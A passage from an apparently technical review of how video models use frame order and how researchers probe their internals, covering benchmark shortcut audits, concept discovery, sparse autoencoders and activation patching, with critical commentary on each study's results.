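| Ordinary | 54.55, 18.2 | 49.79, 17.5 |
| StaticDropout, 10% of units | 55.19, 56.9 | 50.38, 34.2 |
| StaticDropout, 30% of units | 54.55, 53.6 | 51.16, 45.1 |
| StaticDropout, 50% of units | 54.01, 80.0 | 50.06, 51.4 |

The increase in dynamic units is nearly automatic, because the method penalises the units that the measurement counts as static. Accuracy is a more independent check, and it barely changed. The best result on Something-Else was 1.4 points above ordinary dropout, with most of the gain in rare classes. On Something-Something-V2, the network with 80% dynamic units was slightly less accurate than the one trained with no dropout. Training can change the property being measured, but a network with more dynamic units is not necessarily a better classifier.

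### Video language models and TVBench

Video language models answer questions about a clip instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and the wording of the questions can provide additional shortcuts. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) examined MVBench, a widely used set of 20 tasks meant to require reasoning about time. On four of these tasks, GPT-4o scored 62.8% from a single random frame and 65.8% from the video, compared with 23.8% for guessing.

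Models could answer some questions without seeing a single frame. A language model had written many of the answer options, including impossible ones such as "remove something into something". In a counting task, the correct answer was 3 for 90 of the 200 questions. GPT-4o chose 3 for 88 of them without any video and scored about as well as the best video model.

Cores and colleagues designed TVBench to remove these shortcuts. Its ten tasks use short question templates, and the wrong answers also fit the contents of the clip. For example, if the scene changes from a prison to a bus, the wrong answer is a change from the bus to the prison, whereas MVBench offered a change from work to the gym. The table gives the accuracy of Tarsier-34B, one of the strongest video models of 2024, on both benchmarks.

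| Input | MVBench (%) | TVBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Question only | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One frame | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed frames | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Normal video | 67.6 | 55.5 |

Shuffling the frames barely lowered Tarsier's accuracy on MVBench but removed most of its advantage over guessing on TVBench. The model could therefore use frame order, but MVBench questions rarely required it. When the clips were reversed, Tarsier's accuracy on questions about the direction of movement fell from 48.3% to 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It evidently followed the reversed movement and gave the opposite direction, which was scored as wrong because the answer key was for the original clips.

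Many popular models of 2024 scored close to guessing on TVBench even with normal videos, but leading models now score much higher. In their November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report 87.35% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 86.71% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 79.09% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the best open-weight model they tested. However, they had checked the questions against the shortcuts available to 2024 models, so researchers also need to run the shuffled and single-frame tests on each new model to see how much of its score comes from frame order.

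### Benchmark shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

Other benchmarks still had this problem after TVBench. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that shuffling frames barely changed scores on six benchmarks, and sometimes raised them. This was true of LLaVA-OneVision at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the larger model depended no more on frame order than the smaller one.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. It tried increasingly informative shortcuts, starting with the answer options alone and then adding the question, other questions from the benchmark, a single frame or written captions, and finally shuffled or shortened video. A benchmark "breaks" when accuracy with a shortcut comes within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with 32 frames in order.

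On 35 benchmarks, a shortcut with no visual input was enough. Among the 78 other benchmarks with complete results for the next stage, a single frame was enough on only 8. Captions of separate frames, which a language model read together, were enough on 23. Of the benchmarks where none of these was enough, 51 had complete results for the last stage. On those 51, models given shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the full video. Current models therefore often need several frames to answer a benchmark's questions, but seldom need them in order.

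The 96% makes order seem somewhat less important than it is, because it includes correct guesses. If a model scores 30% where guessing gives 25%, it will keep 83% of its accuracy even if shuffling destroys everything it learned from the video. The median also hides large differences. Seven benchmarks whose designers claimed to test temporal reasoning reached the last stage, and accuracy on six of them fell by at least a quarter under shuffling or shortening.

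Newer benchmarks were easier to answer without video. The share that could be answered without any visual input rose from 19% for those released up to 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest this is because language models now write many of the questions and leave clues in the text.

Song and colleagues also selected 840 questions that their shortcuts had failed to answer. On the temporal ones, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.2% from a fixed set of frames and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.7% with tools for choosing and inspecting frames, while human volunteers scored 68%. No open model of up to 8 billion parameters scored above 21%. These open models trailed partly because the researchers had discarded questions that small Qwen3-VL models could answer.

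### Order from the pictures or from the position indices

People can usually answer questions about a reordered video from what it now shows. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five students scored 94.9% on such videos, although nobody had told them about the editing. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how models with 1 to 8 billion parameters work out the order.

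Rahman first separated the benefit of having several frames from the benefit of having them in order. On questions about speed from the TempCompass benchmark, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 were both 11 points more accurate with the full video than with a single frame. Putting shuffled frames back in order added only 1 point for Qwen3-VL and 5 for Molmo2. On questions about changes in properties such as an object's colour, restoring the order added 37 points for both models.

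The two models looked almost identical in these tests, but they got the frame order from different sources. Each picture token carries a position index, which normally agrees with the order of the frames. Rahman reversed the frames of TVBench clips but kept each frame's original index. On questions about the direction of movement, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the direction shown in the reversed frames 65% of the time and the original direction 5% of the time. Molmo2, at the same size, gave the reversed direction 8% of the time and the original direction 67%.

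Molmo2 gave the reversed direction 60% of the time when the indices agreed with the reversed pictures, so it had no general difficulty with backwards clips. Changing only the indices changed its answer, so it was relying on them for the order. A large drop under shuffling therefore shows that a model uses order, but not that it works out the order from changes in the pictures.

Models can also answer based on how events normally unfold instead of what the video shows. TempCompass includes 95 reversed clips, which Rahman gave to seven models as ordinary videos with matching indices. For six of the models, 59% to 75% of the errors were the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% expected if the errors were random. For example, one reversed construction time-lapse shows a building coming down, but the models answered that it was "being constructed".

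## Concepts and features found inside video networks

Reversing a clip or changing its scenery can show that a model uses frame order or background, but not where the network holds that information or in what form. To find out, researchers try to name what the network's internal values represent. They usually name a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer's vector for a clip or token. If the combination is large for clips of a swinging racket and small for other clips, a researcher might name it "swinging racket". Unlike a heatmap, a named direction should mean the same thing in every clip.

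### Concepts that people choose

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced for images in 2018, tests whether a chosen concept matters to a classifier's score. To test whether stripes matter to the score for "zebra", a researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points toward the striped pictures.

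The researcher then tests whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. If a is the layer's vector for a picture, and h is the calculation by which the rest of the network turns a into the score, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets the maximum score of 1. Even two random sets of pictures produce a direction, so the researcher repeats the process with different random sets and checks that the results are statistically significant.

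Saha and colleagues made both static and moving video concepts, because a photograph of a racket cannot define the concept of a swinging racket. They ran an object detector on tennis videos from Kinetics-400 to find people, rackets and balls. For static concepts, they cropped the object from one frame and repeated the crop to make a clip. For moving concepts, they followed one person or racket from frame to frame and cropped around it each time. They tested the concepts on 30 tennis videos, with 25 to 30 clips per concept, at three layers of Video Swin, using a version of TCAV that compares several concepts with each other.

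The static concepts were hard to distinguish from a random one, especially in the early layers, and the random concept still had some importance in the last layer. When the concepts moved, the random one had almost no importance in that layer. In a direct comparison of the static and moving versions of the same concept, only the moving version was important in the last layer.

This is consistent with later layers representing motion, but the learned direction may separate ordinary video from frozen video and have little to do with rackets, because nothing moves in the static clips while every real tennis video contains movement. The moving crops also keep the object in the centre, which removes much of its path across the court. Comparing a swung racket with a carried one would be a better test. Video-TCAV's results also cover only one action in one network.

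### Routing the decision through poses

TCAV examines a trained network, which may also use concepts that nobody tested. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by first scoring a fixed list of concepts, then using a simple classifier to predict the label from those scores alone. *PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses human poses as the concepts because a skeleton shows how a body moves without showing the background.

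They first ran a pose estimator on the training videos to locate 17 points on each body, such as elbows and knees. They cut the pose sequences into short overlapping windows and grouped similar windows into clusters. Each cluster became a concept, represented by its most central example, and a video was a positive example of every concept that appeared in it. They trained a linear layer to predict these concepts from the features of VideoMAE-B, a video transformer with just under 90 million parameters, whose weights they left unchanged. A second linear layer, with most of its weights forced to zero, predicted the action from the concept scores. A concept's contribution to a label is its score multiplied by its weight. Classifying new videos doesn't require the pose estimator.

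The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of human actions, with the number of concepts in brackets.

| What the final classifier receives | KTH-5 | Penn Action | HAA-49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE features, no concepts | 96.52 | 95.31 | 79.57 |
| Concepts described in text | 95.96 (30) | 97.49 (80) | 77.59 (300) |
| Single poses, short list | 95.27 (30) | 97.74 (80) | 81.12 (300) |
| Single poses, long list | 96.94 (3,324) | 97.84 (170) | 82.65 (2,046) |
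| Pose sequences, short list | 96.10 (30) | 97.30 (80) | 78.73 (300) |
| Pose sequences, long list | 96.51 (257) | 97.90 (328) | 83.90 (2,145) |

On HAA-49, which has 49 actions, using 300 pose sequences lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while using 2,145 raised it by 4.3 points. The larger set is harder to read because it has about 44 concepts for every action. Single poses did better than pose sequences in three of the six comparisons in the table, although Lee and colleagues conclude that sequences distinguish actions better.

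With the long lists, the final classifier may also still be using the scenery. VideoMAE-B describes a clip with 768 numbers, which include information about courts and clothing as well as bodies, and a linear layer that turns them into 2,145 scores can preserve all of that information. Even in a short list, the score for a tennis stroke could rise because the clip shows a tennis court. The design guarantees that the decision passes through the concept scores, but not that those scores measure pose.

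Lee and colleagues offer two examples as evidence that the concepts work as intended. When they reversed a clip of a clean and jerk, in which a weightlifter raises a barbell overhead, the model predicted "squat". When the model mistook a tennis forehand for a serve, setting the most influential concept to zero corrected the answer. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) describes a successor, DANCE, which keeps pose sequences for motion but adds separate text concepts for objects and scenes, such as "tennis court". The classifier can then use the court through a scene concept, though information about the court could still leak into the pose scores.

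### Concepts found by clustering

Both methods can find only what their designers put in. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTCD, a method that instead derives concepts from the network's own features. VTCD begins by running 30 videos through a transformer and recording the keys in every attention head. Within each video, a clustering algorithm groups neighbouring positions with similar keys into connected regions that extend through time, called tubelets. One tubelet might cover a hand for as long as it is visible. Earlier methods for images divided the picture by colour or into random crops, whereas tubelets follow differences in the network's features.

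VTCD then averages the features in each tubelet to get one vector, and clusters these vectors across all the videos. Each cluster is a concept. If T is the table of tubelet vectors, the method looks for tables G and C, with no negative entries, that minimise

‖T − TGC‖²

so each concept is built from a weighted combination of actual tubelets. A person can look at the regions in a cluster and suggest a name.

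The last step ranks the concepts by importance. Hiding one concept at a time hardly affects a transformer, because other heads often hold similar information. Kowal and colleagues therefore hide a large random selection of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this thousands of times. A concept's importance is the average loss in performance over the runs that hid it. They checked the ranking with a deletion test on the concepts, where a lower score is better. For a VideoMAE classifier trained on Something-Something-V2, tubelets with the new ranking scored 0.094. Random crops scored 0.240 when ranked by hiding one concept at a time and 0.157 with the new ranking, so both the tubelets and the ranking helped.

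For the action "dropping something into something", the classifier's most important concept covered the object until it fell, then both the object and its container. The second covered the container but not the object, forming a ring. The third covered a fixed region of the frame. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the first two help the network distinguish dropping something into a container from dropping it behind or in front of one.

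They then compared this classifier with three other models: VideoMAE (trained without labels), InternVideo (trained on videos and images with text), and TCOW (which tracks objects that pass out of sight). To find shared concepts, they measured how much the models' regions overlapped, dividing the area common to all of them by the total area they covered. Early layers tended to divide the clip by position and time, and middle layers tracked individual objects. All the models except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic scenes, also tracked hands. In three models, deeper layers picked out a container before anything fell into it.

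They found 40 sets of concepts shared by all four models, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible combinations. But they kept only matches above 15%, which guaranteed a high average. A better comparison would be the number of matches expected by chance. "Universal" is also a strong word for concepts found in four models, two of which share a design and a training dataset, tested on two actions. Two networks can also pick out the same hand for different reasons, one for its colour and the other for its movement.

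The importance ranking has better support. For six actions that involve spilling, Kowal and colleagues ranked VideoMAE's attention heads on training videos and removed the least important third. Accuracy on new videos rose from 37.1% to 41.4%, and computation fell by a third. With half the heads removed, accuracy was still 37.8%.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each region into one main group, but a single patch may show a hand, a cup and a wooden table. A sparse autoencoder describes each token as a combination of a few features from a long list. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

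Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version. If x is a token's vector, the autoencoder calculates

z = TopK(ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), k)

x̂ = W_d z + b

The first line turns the 768 numbers of x into 6,144 feature activations and sets all but the k = 64 largest to zero. The second line reconstructs the token by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. To name a feature, a researcher looks at the clips that activate it most.

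They applied this to two transformers of about the same size as the one in PCBEAR. They ran DINOv2, an image model, on separate frames, while VideoMAE was trained on video. One feature in DINOv2 responded to flat surfaces in many actions. Another responded to a hand pushing something off a table.

Features can switch on and off from frame to frame because the autoencoder processes each token separately and keeps only a fixed number of features, k, so a tiny change can alter which ones it keeps. Suppose k is 2 and three features have activations of 0.90, 0.51 and 0.49. The third is set to zero. If the values in the next frame are 0.90, 0.49 and 0.51, the second feature drops to zero and the third rises from zero to 0.51, although the picture has barely changed. For DINOv2, the average correlation between a feature's values in successive frames fell from 0.435 for the original features to 0.277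 after the autoencoder. Smoothing the activations afterwards raised the correlation to at most 0.280, and a probe's accuracy at recognising actions fell from 19.1% to 7.1%.

Dokme and Vishwanath therefore changed the training. They added a contrastive loss, which rewards the autoencoder for giving the same position similar features in consecutive frames and different features from other patches. For one patch, the loss is

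−log [ exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zₜ, zⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, zₜ₊₁ represents the patch at the same position in the next frame, and the sum runs over that patch and the comparison patches. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates the correct patch from the others. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 to the correct patch and of 0.3 and 0.2 to two others gives a loss of about 0.01. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.3 raises the loss to about 5. Without the comparison patches, the autoencoder could get a perfect score by giving every patch the same features.

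Some versions also used Matryoshka grouping, which trains the first 20% of the features to reconstruct the token on their own. The table shows results for DINOv2 on Something-Something-V2.

| Features | Variance explained | Correlation between frames | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | n/a | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
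| Contrastive loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

More stable features reconstruct the network less accurately, and Dokme and Vishwanath present this as a choice for users. But the most stable version is steadier than DINOv2's own features and leaves 72% of their variance unexplained, so some of its stability must come from the autoencoder. That is a drawback if the aim is to describe the network faithfully. The loss also compares features at fixed positions in the picture. When a hand moves, the patch it leaves changes, but the loss still rewards similar features there. It could therefore discourage features that respond to brief movements. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge that the method assumes a fairly steady camera.

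### Better scores and clearer meanings

Another test measured whether the features help find a video from a written description of its action. The percentages show how often the top result was correct.

| Features | DINOv2 (%) | VideoMAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Reconstructed by the autoencoder | 5.4 | 15.2 |
| Standard autoencoder | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Best contrastive version | 13.1 | 25.1 |

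The contrastive loss made almost no difference. The reconstructed vectors, which are the same length as the originals, gained only 0.8 and 1.8 points, so most of the improvement came from having 6,144 features instead of 768. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that each feature encodes one concept and so matches words more easily, but a longer vector also gives any linear method more inputs to use. In another test, they froze the autoencoder's output directions at random values and trained only the encoder. A probe on its features reached 19.6%, against 19.7% with learned directions, so good probe accuracy is not evidence that the learned directions are meaningful. On Kinetics-400, the standard autoencoder lowered DINOv2's probe accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%.

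An ablation test measured how much the action probe depended on individual features. With the contrastive version of the autoencoder, setting the ten features with the largest weights to zero reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no effect. With the standard autoencoder, removing the top ten reduced accuracy by only one point. Contrastive training had evidently concentrated the useful information in a few features. Removing the top 50 features from the contrastive version did less damage than removing the top ten, leaving accuracy at 13.4%. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such reversals to positive and negative weights that partly cancel out. They removed the features after DINOv2 had run, so the test doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself relies on them.

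Researchers often measure whether a feature has a single meaning by taking the clips that activate it most and calculating how similar their vectors are in the original network. By this measure, VideoMAE's features seemed far clearer than DINOv2's, with scores of about 0.97 and 0.32 to 0.37 respectively. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured similarity with a third network, CLIP, both scored about 0.68. The original gap therefore depended on how each network spaces out clips. If a network places nearly all clips close together, any group of them will look consistent.

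The results were less favorable on a simpler check, which was to count how many of the eight clips that most activated a feature showed the same action. Across the top 50 features, the average was 1.36 for the standard autoencoder and 1.74 for the best version, where the lowest possible count is 1. The features may represent surfaces, objects or hand positions, but few correspond to actions.

The fixed number of active features may contribute to this. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit for recording and changing the internal values of more than 75 vision transformers, including the video models ViViT and V-JEPA. The toolkit can also train sparse autoencoders, though the ready-made ones listed are for image models. On CLIP, the autoencoders used more than 500 features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for a small language model. When they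 were limited to 64 or 128, features still had several meanings. Methods developed for text may therefore need different settings for images, and possibly others for video.

### Features in V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learns without labels by predicting its own internal description of hidden parts of a video. Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, applied a sparse autoencoder to its Large version, which has about 300 million parameters, using videos from cameras that people wore during everyday tasks. Linear classifiers then predicted whether an object changes state in a clip, for example when someone cuts or breaks it. The classifier using the autoencoder's features ranked a random clip with a change above a random clip without one 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.2%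 for the classifier using V-JEPA 2's original features. These results come from a single split of the data, and the two classifiers used different training procedures.

To find features to name, Tjitrahardja looked for those more active around the annotated start of the change than elsewhere. The review covered five clips for each of the top ten features. Five features received names, such as a hand changing its grip on an object or moving it, and five remained ambiguous. However, the review included only clips in which the feature peaked near the start of a change, when the camera usually shows hands working on an object. Such clips might suggest a hand-related name for almost any feature. Tjitrahardja calls the names tentative and recommends larger blinded reviews and causal tests.

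A name that refers to motion needs further evidence. As a ball moves left, it passes through a series of positions, and a set of features that each respond to one position could look like a detector of leftward motion. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, designed a test that such features cannot pass. They generated 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background. The starting positions, many of them outside the picture, were spread so that the ball was equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame. For each video of T frames, they measured how a feature's activation at the ball, aₜ, varied with a property of the motion, such as speed, sₜ:

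C = (1/T) Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄)

If a feature depends only on the ball's position, its expected activation is the same number, μ, in every frame. The expected value of C is then μ/T times the sum of sₜ − s̄, and that sum is always zero. If the average of C is clearly different from zero, the feature depends on more than position. Li and colleagues found such features in VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer but none in DINOv2, as expected, because it processes one frame at a time. The test does not show which property of the motion a feature represents, and a feature that depends on motion can still fail if it is unrelated to the chosen property.

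Motion may not have a single feature to name. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, also using videos of a moving ball. The probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. They then removed the vector direction that the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe found nothing, which took 40 to 50 rounds. When they altered one of these components to change the direction of motion, the decoded angle was still more than 80° from the target. Altering all of them together brought it within half a degree. Individual neurons had preferred directions of motion that together covered the full circle, so a name like "moves left" could describe a neuron correctly without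 explaining how the network represents direction.

### What a name leaves unproved

A feature named after the examples that activate it most strongly is named for when it is active, which may not describe what it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model that was most active when the model stated that it was an AI. When they amplified the feature, the model stopped making these statements and adopted the tone of a contemplative philosopher.

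Changing a feature is informative only if the researcher measures the effect on something independent of the method used to find the feature. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe to detect physically impossible events in VideoMAE, then shifted the network's vectors along the probe's direction. The same probe then classified every test video as impossible, or as possible when the shift was reversed. This result is nearly guaranteed at the layer where the probe is applied, because adding a large enough multiple of the probe's direction will always change its output.

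As a more independent measure, Li and colleagues erased the features that had passed their motion test and checked how well the networks' representations still supported action classification on Something-Something-V2, where order matters. The results varied between models, and erasing motion features was not consistently more harmful than erasing static ones. The motion features provably carry information that position alone cannot explain, but classification did not reliably depend on them. Finding the parts it does depend on requires intervening while the network is running, as *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* does for an action-outcome circuit.

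## Interventions inside video networks

To find out what a network depends on, researchers can change its internal values during a run and see whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces a value with one from another run, and attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to others. Studies that use these methods often add the logit lens, which leaves the run unchanged and shows which word an internal state would produce if the model stopped there.

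### Patching, knockout and the logit lens

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a clip of someone standing up and the same clip reversed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out the procedure. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and stores its internal states. A further run uses the second input, but replaces the state at one layer and position with the stored state from the first. If M is the quantity of interest, the effect of that state is

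effect = M(second input, with the copied state) − M(second input)

For example, if the probability of "standing up" is 0.1 for the reversed clip and 0.7 after the copy, the effect is 0.6. Each combination of layer and position needs its own run, so a model with 32 layers and 1,152 picture tokens would need 36,864 runs to test them all on one clip. Researchers therefore usually patch whole layers or groups of tokens.

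Attention knockout blocks a link between two tokens by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. This also increases the weights on the other tokens being attended to. For example, if a token in frame 8 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three earlier tokens and the researcher blocks the first, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The logit lens passes the vector at an intermediate layer through the model's output layer. For example, the vector for an image patch near a chair might decode to "sit" at layer 15. The output layer was trained on final-layer vectors, so if a word is missing from the decoded output at an earlier layer, the vector there may still encode it in a form the output layer cannot decode.

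### A strike and a gutter ball

In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, published in March 2026, Chereddy applies patching to ViViT-B, a 12-layer video transformer trained on Kinetics. The experiment uses two ten-second bowling videos, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The network labels both "bowling", with logits of 17.0 and 16.5. Kinetics has no labels for success or failure, so the task does not require the network to represent the outcome.

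A linear probe told the two runs apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Chereddy rightly discounted this, because any difference in lighting or background is enough to separate two videos. Chereddy then subtracted one run's internal state from the other's at each layer and measured the length of the difference. It rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer, which Chereddy reads as a signal about the outcome growing stronger. Some of this growth may be unrelated to the bowling outcome, because internal vectors tend to get longer with depth. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Before It Fades* by dividing by the vector's length, but Chereddy does not.

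Chereddy then copied the output of one attention block or one feed-forward block (MLP) at a time from the strike run into the gutter run and measured how much of the final-layer difference each copy recreated. From layer 4 to layer 10, attention blocks recovered 38% to 54% of it and feed-forward blocks 42% to 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the feed-forward blocks compose it into the concept of success.

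Feed-forward blocks did better than attention blocks in six of the seven layers, but usually by only two to seven points, and attention did better in layer 10. Part of the proposed division of labour also follows from the design of any transformer, since only attention can move information between tokens. A feed-forward output copied from the strike run also reflects what earlier layers had already computed about the strike, so copying it can transfer the outcome even if that block only passed that information on.

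The recovery score has a more serious weakness. It is

recovery = (|Δ_patch| / |Δ_strike|) × sign(Δ_patch · Δ_strike)

where Δ_strike is the original difference between the runs and Δ_patch is the change that the copy causes. This compares lengths and checks only that the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and the copy causes a change of (0.1, 5). The score is 50%, although the copy has moved the state only 1% of the way towards the strike. The fourteen reported recoveries add up to 672%, so they cannot be shares of one signal.

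Chereddy also deleted the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball, which Chereddy takes as evidence that the outcome circuit works separately from classification. But the test measured only the "bowling" logit, not the outcome signal, and the visible alley could have kept that logit high.

One pair of videos cannot show whether the circuit represents success or some other difference between the two scenes. Chereddy acknowledges this and names background texture as a possibility. A simple control would be to patch one gutter ball into another. If that recreated as much of the difference between those two clips, the pattern would have little to do with outcomes. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of text models, an effect counts only if it exceeds those of two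 controls: copying states from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and patching randomly chosen attention heads outside the circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour and that the result hold for new examples. The bowling study illustrates the method and offers a hypothesis about one network.

### From frames to question words to the answer

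Kim, Kim and Han (2025) tested far more clips in *Map the Flow*. Their main model is LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image-and-text model with 7 billion parameters that they trained further on 874,000 video examples. It receives 8 frames of 144 tokens each. Its encoder processes each frame separately, so the language model is the first component to combine information across frames. The questions come from five tasks in TVBench, the benchmark built to require frame order, and they analyzed only the questions the model answered correctly.

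For each layer, Kim and colleagues blocked a set of links in the nine-layer window centred on it and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. When they blocked picture tokens from attending to earlier frames, the probability fell most when the window was in the early-to-middle layers. The same block had little effect in most tasks on the original image model, which had no video training. Video training had apparently taught the model to compare frames in those layers.

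They then blocked the same links throughout the first half of the network (layers 1 to 16) and, separately, throughout the second half. The table shows how much accuracy fell on questions that the intact model had answered correctly.

| Task | Answer options | First half blocked (points) | Second half blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene transition | 2 | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Action sequence | 2 | 20.2 | 0.7 |
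| Action antonym (such as standing up or sitting down) | 2 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Moving direction | 4 | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| Object count | 4 | 60.8 | 1.2 |

In free answers, the blocked model described a person standing up as sitting down and a sphere moving right as moving left. The accuracy drops differ less between tasks than they appear to, because guessing gets half of the two-option questions right and a quarter of the four-option ones. Scene transition showed about 36% of the drop that pure guessing would produce, and object count about 81%. The question tokens still had access to every frame in this test, so the model evidently relies on picture tokens having exchanged information beforehand, and the question tokens cannot fully make up for the loss of that exchange by comparing frames themselves.

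Blocking other connections showed that the picture tokens pass information to the question's tokens in the early-to-middle layers, and that those pass it to the final token, where the answer begins, in the middle-to-late layers. The sequence is clear in Mini-InternVL-4B, a smaller model that Kim and colleagues also trained on video. The figures are average percentage changes in the answer's probability on the action antonym task.

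| Blocked link | Layers 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame to later frame | −11.1 | −11.5 | −3.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Video to question | −24.4 | −35.0 | −15.9 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Question to final token | −1.3 | −5.9 | −30.8 | −46.8 | −14.1 |

Most of the information that reached the final token from the prompt came from the words of the correct option, such as "take off jacket". In three tasks, information passed directly from the video to those words. In the moving direction and object count tasks, it passed first to the part of the question that named the object, and from there to the option. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct option started to rise at about layer 20, as the transfer from video to question was ending.

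Kim and colleagues used the logit lens on a 13-billion-parameter version to see which words the picture tokens decoded to. Object words such as "door" and "laptop" appeared in very early layers, while words they class as temporal appeared from the middle layers onward. The 13 temporal words include "open", "throw", "sit", "hold", "on" and "up". A single frame can show what several of these words describe, so the result may reflect verbs appearing later than nouns as much as it reflects time.

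Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitProbe*, found a different pattern in 7-billion-parameter models from the LLaVA family, where both object and action words became readable only in the middle-to-late layers. They used a stricter measure, checking only tokens lying on the relevant object and counting a match if the top word named the target concept, whereas Kim and colleagues counted listed words at any picture token. The layer at which a concept "emerges" depends partly on how it is measured.

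### Keeping only the route

If information follows this route, the model should stay accurate without the other attention links. Kim and colleagues kept attention between frames in layers 6 to 15, from video to question in layers 6 to 20, and from question to final token in layers 16 to 25. They cut the direct link from video to final token in every layer, as well as links into the video and question tokens in later layers. These cuts removed 58% of all attention links in the main model. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 51.2% on TVBench and from 30.2% to 29.2% on TOMATO, another benchmark of reasoning about time. Cutting the same number of links at random lowered accuracy to 40.1% on TVBench and 23.1% on TOMATO.

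They chose the layers using the action antonym task, part of TVBench, so the other benchmarks are the fairer test. On LongVideoBench, which has longer videos, accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.5%. On TVBench and TOMATO, none of the three other models they tried lost more than a point, and VideoLLaMA3-7B gained two points on TVBench.

The 58% is less surprising than it sounds because picture tokens make up about nine-tenths of the input. Roughly four-fifths of all links therefore join one picture token to another, and those links matter little in the model's later layers. Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Causality Matters* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could discard every picture token from layer 20 of 28 onward with accuracy changing by no more than 0.2 points. Random cutting is also a weak comparison, because it damages early and late layers alike. The experiment shows that the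 kept links are enough for about the same average score, but answers to individual questions may still differ.

### Wrong answers, narrow windows and open questions

Kim and colleagues analysed only correct answers to exclude guesses, but some guesses are correct by chance. The model scored 51.5% on TVBench, where random guessing scores about 33%. If the model could either answer a question reliably or only guess at random, nearly half of its correct answers across the benchmark were lucky guesses. The traced route is therefore an average over questions the model could answer and questions it guessed correctly.

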